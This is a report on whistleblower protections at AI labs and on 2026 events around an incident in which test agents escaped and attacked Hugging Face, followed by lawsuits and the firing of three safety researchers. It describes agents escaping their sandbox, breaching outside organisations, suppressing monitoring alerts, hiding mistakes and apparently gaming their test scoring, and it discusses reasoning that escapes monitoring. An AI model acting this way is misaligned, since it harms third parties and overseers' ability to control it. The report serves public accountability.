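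Official penalties for retaliation under SB 53 are capped at $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million for other breaches of the law. SB 53 offers whistleblowers no rewards like the SEC's. It is also unclear what would happen after a report. LawAI found that the attorney general has no clear mandate to act on a danger that breaks no law, and that no federal agency has established authority over such dangers. The attorney general can pass a report to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but might not be able to order the lab to stop.

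### The first year

By mid-October 2026, nobody was publicly known to have used SB 53's whistleblower clauses. This is weak evidence that nobody had, because reports to the attorney general are exempt from California's public records law and internal reports stay inside the company. Starting 1 January 2027, the attorney general must publish an annual summary of covered employees' reports, with names removed, which should provide the first official count.

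The best-known allegation that a lab had broken SB 53 came from outside the lab. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing its latest models without the risk assessments it had committed to publish, including on loss of control. Outsiders could see that the assessments were missing, but the law most needs insiders when a published assessment misrepresents the tests behind it, because outsiders cannot see those tests.

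A possible test of SB 53 arose in early October, after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported their allegation that the company had punished them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information. People in such jobs probably count as covered employees, but the law would protect what they told managers or officials about a qualifying danger or breach, not what they told an outside evaluator.

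SB 53 also does not apply where federal law preempts it. In December 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the US attorney general to sue states over their AI laws, so SB 53's long-term future is uncertain.

### New York and the European Union

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's own safety law for frontier developers, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. According to the Public Press, the act relies on existing state law to protect whistleblowers. Employees there seem better protected than those in California, because section 740 of New York's Labor Law does not limit protection to reports of catastrophic risk and also covers contractors and former staff. But most of the leading American labs are based in California, and a New York statute does little for a researcher who lives and works in San Francisco.

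The European Union goes further. Its 2019 whistleblower directive requires member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law, and since August 2026 this has included breaches of the EU's AI Act. The country appendix to OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) describes how these rules apply to its European staff. Where EU law requires it, protection extends to former employees, job applicants, contractors, shareholders and board members. It can also cover disclosures to the media if an earlier report led to no appropriate action in time, if there is an imminent danger to the public, or if going to the authorities would risk retaliation or the loss of evidence. In Europe, OpenAI therefore already has to accept something close to the "Right to Warn" letter's most disputed demand, that staff be free to go public after other processes have failed.

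The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the makers of general-purpose models sold in the EU, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. The tool accepts anonymous, encrypted reports and lets the office ask follow-up questions without learning who sent them. An employee in California could use it, and the office might act on the report because the AI Act applies to American companies that sell in Europe. But protection against dismissal depends on the laws of EU countries, and SB 53 does not list foreign regulators among the recipients of reports it protects, so anonymity would be the main safeguard for most staff of US labs.

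### The campaign to publish company policies

In July 2025 the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI, 2025), a Berlin-based non-profit, launched a campaign asking AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. More than 35 organisations and individuals signed on. Only OpenAI had already published its policy, in October 2024, after the scandal over its exit agreements. AIWI argued that if the rules are secret, staff cannot judge whether a reporting channel is safe and outsiders cannot find its faults. Such a policy contains no trade secrets, so a lab has little commercial reason to hide it.

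The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* (2026) reported that one company, which it did not name, answered with a cease-and-desist letter. It also reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and others had lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections because they might expose trade secrets. Anthropic nevertheless endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, after amendments narrowed it.

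The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, surveyed them for the Winter 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index. In the answers reproduced in the institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), OpenAI pointed to its public policy, while Anthropic and xAI said they had policies but had not made them public. Anthropic added that it planned to share more soon, according to the institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025).

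Anthropic published part of its whistleblowing policy in December 2025, covering suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for handling dangerous models. It kept the rest private. In *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), the campaign group AIWI called Anthropic the first lab to publish without pressure from regulators or a scandal. That is generous, because SB 53's duties began two weeks later, and the EU's code of practice for AI developers, which Anthropic had signed, lists publishing such a policy as an example of a healthy risk culture.

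OpenAI expanded its Raising Concerns Policy from three pages to 13 on 12 January 2026. AIWI had sent the company a critique, and judged that the new version at least partly addressed eight of its 13 recommendations (*OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy*, 2026). OpenAI told AIWI that the revision was already under way. SB 53 probably influenced the revision more than the critique did, since the law had taken effect 11 days earlier and the new policy links to it.

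| Lab | Published policy, January 2026 | Who receives a safety report | Who may use it | Reports to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | The compliance team, directly or through an anonymous line | Employees and contractors; former staff where EU law requires | Protected if made to authorities; to the media only as EU law allows |
| Anthropic | In part | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president if the report concerns that officer | Employees and board members, and apparently research partners | Some protection, described in its survey answers |
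| Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI | No | Not public | Not public | Not public |

### What a policy is worth to an employee

OpenAI's definition of a safety concern is far broader than SB 53's. It covers any good-faith concern that a product could harm customers, third parties or society, and lists gaps in testing before a launch as an example. Staff may go to an outside authority without telling OpenAI first. The protection is weaker when the authority has no power to act, which is often the case for dangers that break no law.

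OpenAI's compliance team reviews a safety concern with experts and may pass it to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee, or conclude that the right people have already made the decision. Under the policy, this review is expressly not a formal investigation. AIWI praised OpenAI for promising to acknowledge reports within two business days and send an update within 30 days, but those promises appear only in the section on misconduct. If someone raises a safety concern anonymously, OpenAI promises to tell them when the review has ended. The policy does not include the monthly updates that SB 53 requires, though OpenAI may provide them in practice.

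The policy also lists "unauthorized disclosure to third parties, including media leaks" as misconduct that staff should report. OpenAI had made the same distinction when it first published its policy, which said that employees may raise concerns but that current and former staff may not reveal trade secrets except in a legally protected disclosure. A researcher who wants to discuss a test result with an outside expert therefore has to decide whether the conversation would count as raising a concern or as an unauthorized disclosure.

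AIWI warns that employees may be unable to enforce these promises in court, because American contracts usually preserve the employer's right to dismiss at will. OpenAI could also withdraw any promises that go beyond what the law requires. AIWI cites a finding that 95 per cent of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had first reported internally. Much of that figure may reflect how common internal reporting is, since about three-quarters of the SEC's award recipients had also gone to their employers first.

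AIWI's interviews with current and former lab staff suggest that many do not know or understand their company's whistleblowing system. AIWI's *AI Companies* quotes one insider who expected official channels to bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation". AIWI did not say how many people it had interviewed, and those who talk to a whistleblower support group are probably more distrustful than their colleagues. The labs could show whether this distrust is justified by publishing how many reports they receive, how they respond and how many whistleblowers later left. In a 2024 study of about 70 Dutch companies, 54 per cent published statistics on whistleblowing cases. AIWI found no AI lab that did so regularly, although Anthropic had given METR some informal figures.

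## Warnings from inside the labs around the Hugging Face attack, 2026

The labs' policies and California's SB 53 both steer employees towards raising a danger inside the company first. In 2026 two OpenAI employees did so, e-mailing top executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Months later, in July, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks of many steps on its own.) The public learned about the e-mails at the end of September, from The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*.

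### The e-mails and the answer

The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time. According to the two employees, the company added no security measures. Reporters had seen the e-mails, so the story is better supported than earlier ones about rushed testing, whose sources mostly spoke from memory. But the newspaper paraphrased the e-mails instead of printing them, so readers cannot tell whether the employees foresaw agents escaping or wanted closer supervision as good practice.

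Employees also told the newspaper that colleagues had raised similar worries for months and had asked about weaknesses in the type of software OpenAI used to manage day-to-day safety. They said the company brushed the questions aside or acted too slowly each time. Drew Pusateri, a spokesperson, replied that OpenAI took all such concerns seriously, had internal channels for them and recognised "a need to move faster". In his quoted reply, he did not dispute the exchange with the executives.

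Some caution is needed because a reporter who starts from an accident will naturally hear about the warnings that came true, and a company of OpenAI's size must receive many that do not. In this case, though, OpenAI itself supplied supporting evidence. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) summarises the company's technical report on the attack, published on 26 August. In late May, an internal team noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, responders traced it to the agents, and on-call staff decided that they did not need to stop the test. OpenAI conceded that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response".

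This only partly supports the two employees, who had complained of too little monitoring. On 27 June the monitoring worked, but people let the test continue. Better alarms may not prevent that if a lab's staff are reluctant to delay a release. In late October OpenAI said that when it replayed the attack, its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026). Better monitoring would probably have helped, although OpenAI already knew what the attack looked like when it ran this test.

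The two employees would have had uncertain legal protection if the executives had punished them for their e-mails. SB 53 would have protected them only if they had good reason to believe that they were reporting a breach of law or a catastrophic risk, which would have been hard to show if they knew only that there was little supervision. They would have had a better case if OpenAI had promised more monitoring in its published safety framework than it was doing.

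If the employees who raised concerns had used the anonymous channel that SB 53 requires, OpenAI would also have had to share their report with its directors. That might have mattered because employees said that Greg Brockman, the company's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many everyday security decisions and that Altman was not closely involved.

Outside security researchers told the Times of a similar reception. In July the security firm Hacktron reported a way to break into OpenAI's systems that could have let it read employees' internal messages. Stuckey wrote that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths, though he later apologised and OpenAI paid them $6,500. In September the non-profit Objective-See Foundation reported a flaw that exposed users' private chats on a compromised device. OpenAI fixed it and paid $500 only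 after one of the foundation's researchers contacted Stuckey and friends at the company directly. These researchers had much less to lose than an employee. Their experience suggests that the slow response to the two e-mails was not simply due to managers distrusting their own safety staff.

### How the attack became public

Hugging Face, the victim, brought the attack to light. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July and Hugging Face's disclosure to 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably been responsible, and the next day it announced an "unprecedented cyber incident", as Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) recounts. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI claims to have realised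 it had lost control of the agents only after Hugging Face told it about the attack.

Hugging Face was freer to speak than any insider because it had no employee confidentiality agreement with OpenAI, no equity that OpenAI could cancel, and users of its own to warn. The protections that legislators and campaigners had argued over since 2024 concerned employees and played no part in this disclosure.

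OpenAI deserves some credit for naming itself within a day of reaching its conclusion, though it might not have volunteered the incident if Hugging Face had noticed nothing. In May the company had seen agents reach the internet without permission, but it did not describe those episodes publicly until August. Anthropic and Meta also said nothing about break-ins by their own models until after the attack on Hugging Face. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported, and Meta made a similar admission. The order of events suggests that Hugging Face's notice prompted the other labs to check their own records, or at least made silence look riskier.

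On 26 August, the day OpenAI published its technical report, METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, published their own accounts. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test would score them. Hugging Face could not have known either fact, and the investigators could learn them only because OpenAI gave them access to its records. A month later another independent group revealed more, including attempts by the agents to contact Anthropic's model Claude.

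The known scale of the problem grew as more people investigated it. By late September the Times had counted about a dozen incidents in which OpenAI's systems had breached or tried to breach outside organisations, hidden mistakes or otherwise acted without instructions. In November the California attorney general, Rob Bonta, who has the power to issue subpoenas, said OpenAI had admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times' *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these were cases the company reported itself, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

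OpenAI's August report disclosed that staff had missed technical signals, but not that executives had heard a warning about monitoring and put the release date first. Insiders revealed that to the Times. Representative Greg Casar had written to OpenAI about the attack, and the company's reply of 31 August also left out the employees' warnings. He and 19 other House Democrats complained about the omission in a second letter on 29 October.

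### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's announcement, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported the first day's count, and the number of signatories passed 1,200 within another day. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research. They added that progress might then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and that each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone.

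The signatories' one request was that the US government support an international effort to create the technical and governance means "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* stressed that they were not calling for a pause or for slowing today's models. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a commentary published the next day, Zvi Mowshowitz argued that people with very different views could sign because of this wording and because the letter did not spell out the danger of extinction. Someone could support the request and still think those means would never be needed.

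The "Right to Warn" letter of June 2024 asked employers to give up some of their power over staff, and current OpenAI employees signed it only anonymously. The 2026 statement asked nothing of employers, so several of the people in charge could sign it too, including Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Amodei's signature makes it hard to call the statement dissent.

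The companies could therefore reply easily. Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI agreed with potentially pacing development and hoped to contribute to work led by the US government, while Anthropic was "glad to see broad agreement". Altman said on a podcast that day that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". Meta declined to comment, although its chief AI scientist, Shengjia Zhao, had signed.

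John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who now works at the lab Thinking Machines, wrote in a note beside his signature that the statement could establish "common knowledge" that coordination might become necessary. A researcher who privately worries about the pace may assume that colleagues and rivals do not, and a public list of names corrects that assumption. Schulman also wanted the labs to start designing coordination mechanisms themselves before the government became involved. The signatories left this demand out of their shared text, where it would have committed the employers who signed to act.

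The attack probably did more to publicize the statement than to prompt it. Staff at rival companies would have found it hard to agree on a text and collect over 1,100 names in a week. The text concerns automated research and does not mention Hugging Face. Anthropic had also argued in the preceding months that the world should have the option of a temporary slowdown.

### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

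Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, publicly resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from large amounts of data, and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reported that he wrote "Neither company is acting responsibly" and accused both of "gambling with our lives". He said he was leaving the industry.

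Coxon had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic earlier in the year because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, and he found its safety efforts sincere, according to an account of his Wall Street Journal interview in the Greek news site Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. But he argued that no company could responsibly build AI that exceeds human abilities across a wide range of tasks without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. He said researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He thought events could already be out of control by the end of 2027.

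The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied, "Jacob is correct here". Alignment science is research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He thought that Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". The percentage is his personal estimate and cannot be tested. His statement about the missing plan is more informative, because he is responsible for that work.

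Coxon and Hubinger agreed about the danger but disagreed about what a worried employee should do. If everyone who shares Coxon's view resigns, the labs will keep only their least concerned staff, and nobody will remain to object to a bad release. If they all stay, their presence will reassure recruits and customers that responsible people are in charge while the race goes on. Resigning was an easier choice for Coxon than it would have been for Hubinger, because Coxon had worked on making models more capable and his departure took nothing away from Anthropic's safety staff.

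He disclosed no test results or documents in his widely reported statements. He offered his own judgement, which was credible because of the job he had given up, and it spread much further than most leaks.

On 5 October, Coxon repeated his warnings to the New York City Council at the request of its speaker, Julie Menin. "We do not know how to control any AI system yet," he said, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*. He thought humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI. He supported a slowdown and thought a proposed city "kill switch" for rogue systems would be useful only in the short term. Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI in 2024, and Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, also testified.

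OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also agreed to send representatives to the hearing after Menin's office warned that it could subpoena them. SpaceX's AI unit, the former xAI, did not appear, and Menin said she would ask a judge to enforce a subpoena. Dugan reported in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* that Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI, asked how likely the worst case was, said she did not know, and that a 1, 10 or 20 per cent chance of catastrophe would be equally unacceptable. When council members asked about safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed, Dwyer said the company had strong policies against retaliation.

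The council was considering bills that would protect whistleblowers and give them a share of any fines resulting from their reports. A city law could not force a lab in San Francisco to slow its research, but Menin hoped it would prompt the federal government to act.

### Amodei's essay and the replies

On 12 September, four days after Coxon's resignation, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed outside evaluators embedded in the labs, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. He committed Anthropic to taking the first step on its own. Altman agreed and pledged to match that commitment, and Musk posted "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI.

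*AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026) presented the chief executives' support for a slowdown as following Coxon's warnings. The order is correct, but Coxon probably did not cause their support. Amodei had signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July, and Altman had talked about pacing on the day it appeared. By September both companies had also had to explain break-ins by their own models. At most, Coxon affected when the essay came out and how many people read it.

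Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. President Trump dismissed fears about AI as a "hoax", and at the end of September he and company leaders signed the voluntary agreement that largely lets the companies police themselves. These refusals mattered especially because everyone calling for a slowdown had said that no company could slow down alone. With one large lab and the US government unwilling, Amodei and Altman could promise to support coordination without having to slow down much themselves.

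### The work that OpenAI and Anthropic stopped

The two companies stopped some work, for their own reasons. OpenAI gave the August dates in *Path to Astra* (2026), its account of preparing the model GPT-6 Astra for release. Anthropic described its measures on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The reinforcement learning in the table is training by trial and reward.

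| When in 2026 | Company | What it stopped | Nearest cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning aimed at models for release, for two weeks; its largest planned run waited until 28 August | The attack on Hugging Face |
| August | Anthropic | External cyber evaluations, and riskier training environments for several weeks | Break-ins by its own models |
| September | OpenAI | Other training, testing and use of tools by its most capable models | An agent that got past new safeguards |
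| 28 September | OpenAI | The planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Objections from its researchers after internal tests |

OpenAI's August pause came after a public accident. Employees had asked for less drastic measures by e-mail in the spring and got nothing. The company's own tests may also have played a part. Reuters reported that on 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached "critical", the most dangerous level for cyber abilities in its safety framework. That alone would have been a reason to tighten its controls. Anthropic's halt resulted from problems in its own tests, but it disclosed them only after the attack on Hugging Face became a scandal, so Hugging Face deserves some indirect credit for that halt too.

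News agencies gave different reasons for OpenAI's broader pause in September. The Press Trust of India relayed the company's account that an agent had got past new restrictions on internet access on 20 September. The Associated Press linked the pause to incidents in the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. The company's account better explains why the pause was so broad, since a lab whose new safeguards have just failed has reason to stop tests as well as training. A review of past activity had also found other unauthorised connections that nobody had noticed. But press coverage was adding to the pressure. On 23 September the Times reported attempts to breach four more targets, and the BBC reported that an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website.

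OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case in 2026 of insiders stopping a release. The company attributed the decision to security concerns that its researchers had raised, according to the Times. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Months earlier, executives had told worried staff that tests must not delay a launch.

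The researchers could point to test results, while the two employees in the spring had criticised a procedure. Since then, OpenAI had also experienced the attack and was answering questions from investigators in several states. It had started rolling out GPT-6 Astra at the beginning of September, so it could hold back a successor and still offer customers a new model. The Times's report on the ignored e-mails came after the decision and mentioned it, so the report did not cause it, although executives may have known that the newspaper was asking questions.

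All these measures were concessions. OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident it had additional safeguards in place, and it kept that judgement for itself.

### What officials did

State officials were the first to act. In late August the Alabama attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the attack, and others had asked the company to preserve its documents. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a coalition of 15 states that accused the company of running an experimental model without adequate safeguards or oversight. These actions all followed from what Hugging Face and OpenAI had made public.

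On 30 September a Federal Trade Commission official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating AI companies across the industry, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. If so, neither the attack nor the ignored e-mails can have prompted it, though they may have widened its scope.

Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on OpenAI the same month, according to his office's account in The Vanguard USA (2026), or in October, according to International Business Times. On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company in San Francisco. A year earlier he had reached the written understanding with OpenAI that allowed its restructuring. In the lawsuit he makes two claims:

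- OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, partly by telling the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight.
- Its testing is a "public nuisance", a legal term for conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people.

Both claims rest on laws much older than SB 53, although a breach of another statute can count as unfair competition. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), he is asking the court to order secure test environments and proper monitoring, and to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. He also wants civil penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a judge counted each of the 80 known incidents once, the total would be about $200,000 per defendant, a trivial sum for OpenAI. A judge could count differently, for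 example by the number of people misled. The proposed order on testing is still the more serious threat, because it would make binding the safeguards that OpenAI can now change at will.

Pusateri answered that the state was singling out OpenAI "over a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". The point is partly fair, since Anthropic, Google and Meta have all reported similar escapes, but it does not address the claim that OpenAI itself gave misleading assurances. Pusateri also said that the company had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. Bonta claims that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public material, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages.

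Much of the state's case nevertheless relies on what OpenAI itself has disclosed, including an admission in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. Other labs may conclude that such disclosures will be used against them in court, and publish less. A court case can partly make up for that, because the state can ask a judge to order OpenAI to produce internal records.

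The e-mails to executives, for example, are embarrassing in a newspaper but could be evidence in court that the company knew its monitoring was poor when it assured the public otherwise. To show how serious the danger is, Bonta has already quoted a warning by current and former OpenAI employees of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". His central allegation, that the attack was the predictable result of a culture that put growth and speed first, is also close to what the two employees described. He would probably have sued without them, given the attack and OpenAI's own admissions.

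Journalists influenced a second lawsuit more directly. On 12 November four campaign groups, including Public Citizen, prepared a complaint against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI units under the same competition law. The opening paragraph of Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites articles by the Times, the BBC and ABC News for a series of break-ins and cases of misuse. The groups had no subpoena power, so they depended on what reporters had found.

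### The pause and the lawsuit going into December

OpenAI's pause on its most capable models was still in force on 29 October, according to the letter from Casar and his colleagues. They asked Altman to keep it until independent oversight was in place, to promise not to dismiss staff who share safety information, and to answer 11 sets of questions by 13 November. It is unclear whether OpenAI had lifted any part of the pause by December. The letter from the members of Congress was not binding, and the company could lift the pause without anyone's permission.

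No court had ruled on any of the allegations in the California case when International Business Times reported on them in November. A defendant in California normally has 30 days after receiving a complaint to respond, so in December the two sides would still have been exchanging their first court filings. Unless a judge grants a temporary order, the state cannot hold OpenAI to any particular testing standard until the case ends or the company settles.

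## The firing of three OpenAI safety researchers and the dispute over confidentiality

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, two of whom had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information. The researchers said they had kept the company's secrets, and that the firings would scare colleagues out of working with outside experts. Two earlier firings at OpenAI had led to arguments over whether the company was enforcing its rules or removing a critic.

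### Two earlier dismissals

In April 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks, after an internal investigation. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* noted that it was unclear what they had supposedly leaked. Aschenbrenner had worked on the superalignment team and was an ally of Sutskever. He also appeared to be one of the few employees who had not signed the letter demanding Altman's return, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*.

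That June, Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the supposed leak was a planning document on safety and security. He said he had removed anything sensitive and sent it to three outside researchers for feedback. He had also sent board members a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies, and he said the company had named the memo as a major reason for dismissing him. OpenAI replied that his concerns had not led to his departure and that it disagreed with his account of its security. Neither side appears to have published the planning document, so outsiders cannot judge whether it contained secrets.

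The safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026 had opposed a risky planned product called "adult mode", which would let adults have sexual conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI still says it dismissed her for sexual discrimination, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues comment that almost nobody can prove such a dismissal was retaliation, and that the employees who remain notice this.

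In her case the alleged offence was unrelated to the warning, so a court could examine the two separately. In Aschenbrenner's case they overlapped, because OpenAI objected to him sharing a document to get advice about safety. The 2026 dismissals are hard to judge for the same reason.

### The campaign for readable reasoning

Since late 2024, OpenAI and its competitors have built reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Staff or another program can read these steps for signs that a model plans to deceive its users or cheat on a task. In 2025 two of the three fired researchers, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, led a paper urging companies to preserve this ability to see how AI agents make decisions. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a co-author, as were senior figures at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. All three then joined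 OpenAI.

The method works only while a model has to write its steps down. A model with a different internal design could do more of the work in calculations that people cannot read. In the summer of 2026 some AI company staff were discussing efforts to build such models, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation republished by the Hindustan Times. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid them. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal OpenAI Slack channel whose two dozen members included Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist.

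By August, Balesni and several colleagues had written a similar proposal. Balesni said he had discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also said OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt, and that he had then sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

Korbak was also in touch with Greenblatt because Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, and METR had hired Greenblatt to help analyse the agents' records. They communicated through OpenAI's Slack and through Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Korbak had complained internally that METR would not get enough access. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property. The outside investigators got two days on site at first and six in the end, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent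 assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

Wang co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. Her main concern was speed, and she was one of 394 OpenAI employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier".

The three researchers argued their case openly in company channels and to senior people, and Pachocki publicly expressed the same worry about losing readable reasoning. Their views were well known for months before OpenAI acted against them, which weakens the theory that it fired them simply for holding those views.

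### The leak investigation

On 1 September, two days before OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra, The Information reported that the model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused" but also warned of an industry race to build models that nobody could monitor. The researchers said Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, and one of Korbak's tasks had been to find out why.

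Within weeks OpenAI announced internally that it was investigating the leak. Its security team questioned several employees, including the three researchers, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. California generally forbids employers to demand access to an employee's personal messages, but makes an exception for investigations of misconduct. On some of the phones, investigators found Signal chats with Greenblatt that the users had set to auto-delete. Balesni said the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. A week later OpenAI called the three researchers into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

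Greenblatt, who has since worked for METR, denies having given The Information anything confidential. Deleted messages cannot show whether he or the researchers are telling the truth. An investigator may suspect that someone deleted them to hide a leak, but many people who handle sensitive information delete messages so that a thief cannot read them later. Korbak called this a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. But OpenAI had not approved Signal for company business, and anyone who uses an unapproved app with automatic deletion loses the messages that could best prove their innocence.

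### The case against each researcher

OpenAI has not published its reasons for each dismissal. The table lists the reasons the researchers say they received. Their replies come from their public posts and interviews and from Korbak, Wang and Balesni's letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*.

| Researcher | Reason the company gave | Researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, including through unapproved channels | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still writing the rules for the investigation as it went along |
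| Balesni | Talking too much to outside safety organisations | He had permission to speak to Greenblatt, removed sensitive details and kept his managers informed |
| Wang | Repeatedly opening an executive's e-mail | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked; she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it within minutes |

Balesni and Korbak also said OpenAI's leaders cited their use of disappearing messages. A spokeswoman confirmed that the messaging app Signal was unapproved but said its use was not the sole reason for the firings. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that he had received nothing in writing and no details of what he had supposedly said or done. Balesni thought the company was implying that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied.

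The case against Wang is the least clear. OpenAI told the Journal that it had no problem with her access to the executive's mailbox. It may have objected to something she did with a message, but she says she shared the contents with nobody. In their letter, the three also mentioned rumours about a "shared board-level memo" and said nobody had ever put this allegation to them.

On 9 October OpenAI's research leaders said the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They said they would not debate the details because they generally kept employment matters private. OpenAI may well have evidence that it cannot publish without revealing the secrets at issue. But readers have only its word that such evidence exists,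 while the researchers have given specific accounts that documents could contradict.

OpenAI did not publicly accuse any of the three of leaking the story to The Information. The researchers say they had no reason to leak it, because the article undermined their work towards an agreement among companies on unreadable designs. That is only partly persuasive, since another opponent of such designs might have thought publicity would help. On the available evidence, OpenAI was probably looking for a leaker and then decided that the researchers' contacts with outsiders were themselves an offence. It is much less clear whether the company would have dismissed employees who were not as outspoken for the same conduct.

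### The letters of 8 and 29 October

On 8 October, the three made public their letter to the Safety and Security Committee and two advisory bodies. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, and not to use the firings as a "pretext" for abandoning it. They also asked the company not to adopt any development that would make its models harder to monitor, as long as its safety work relied on monitoring. Finally, they asked for clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are".

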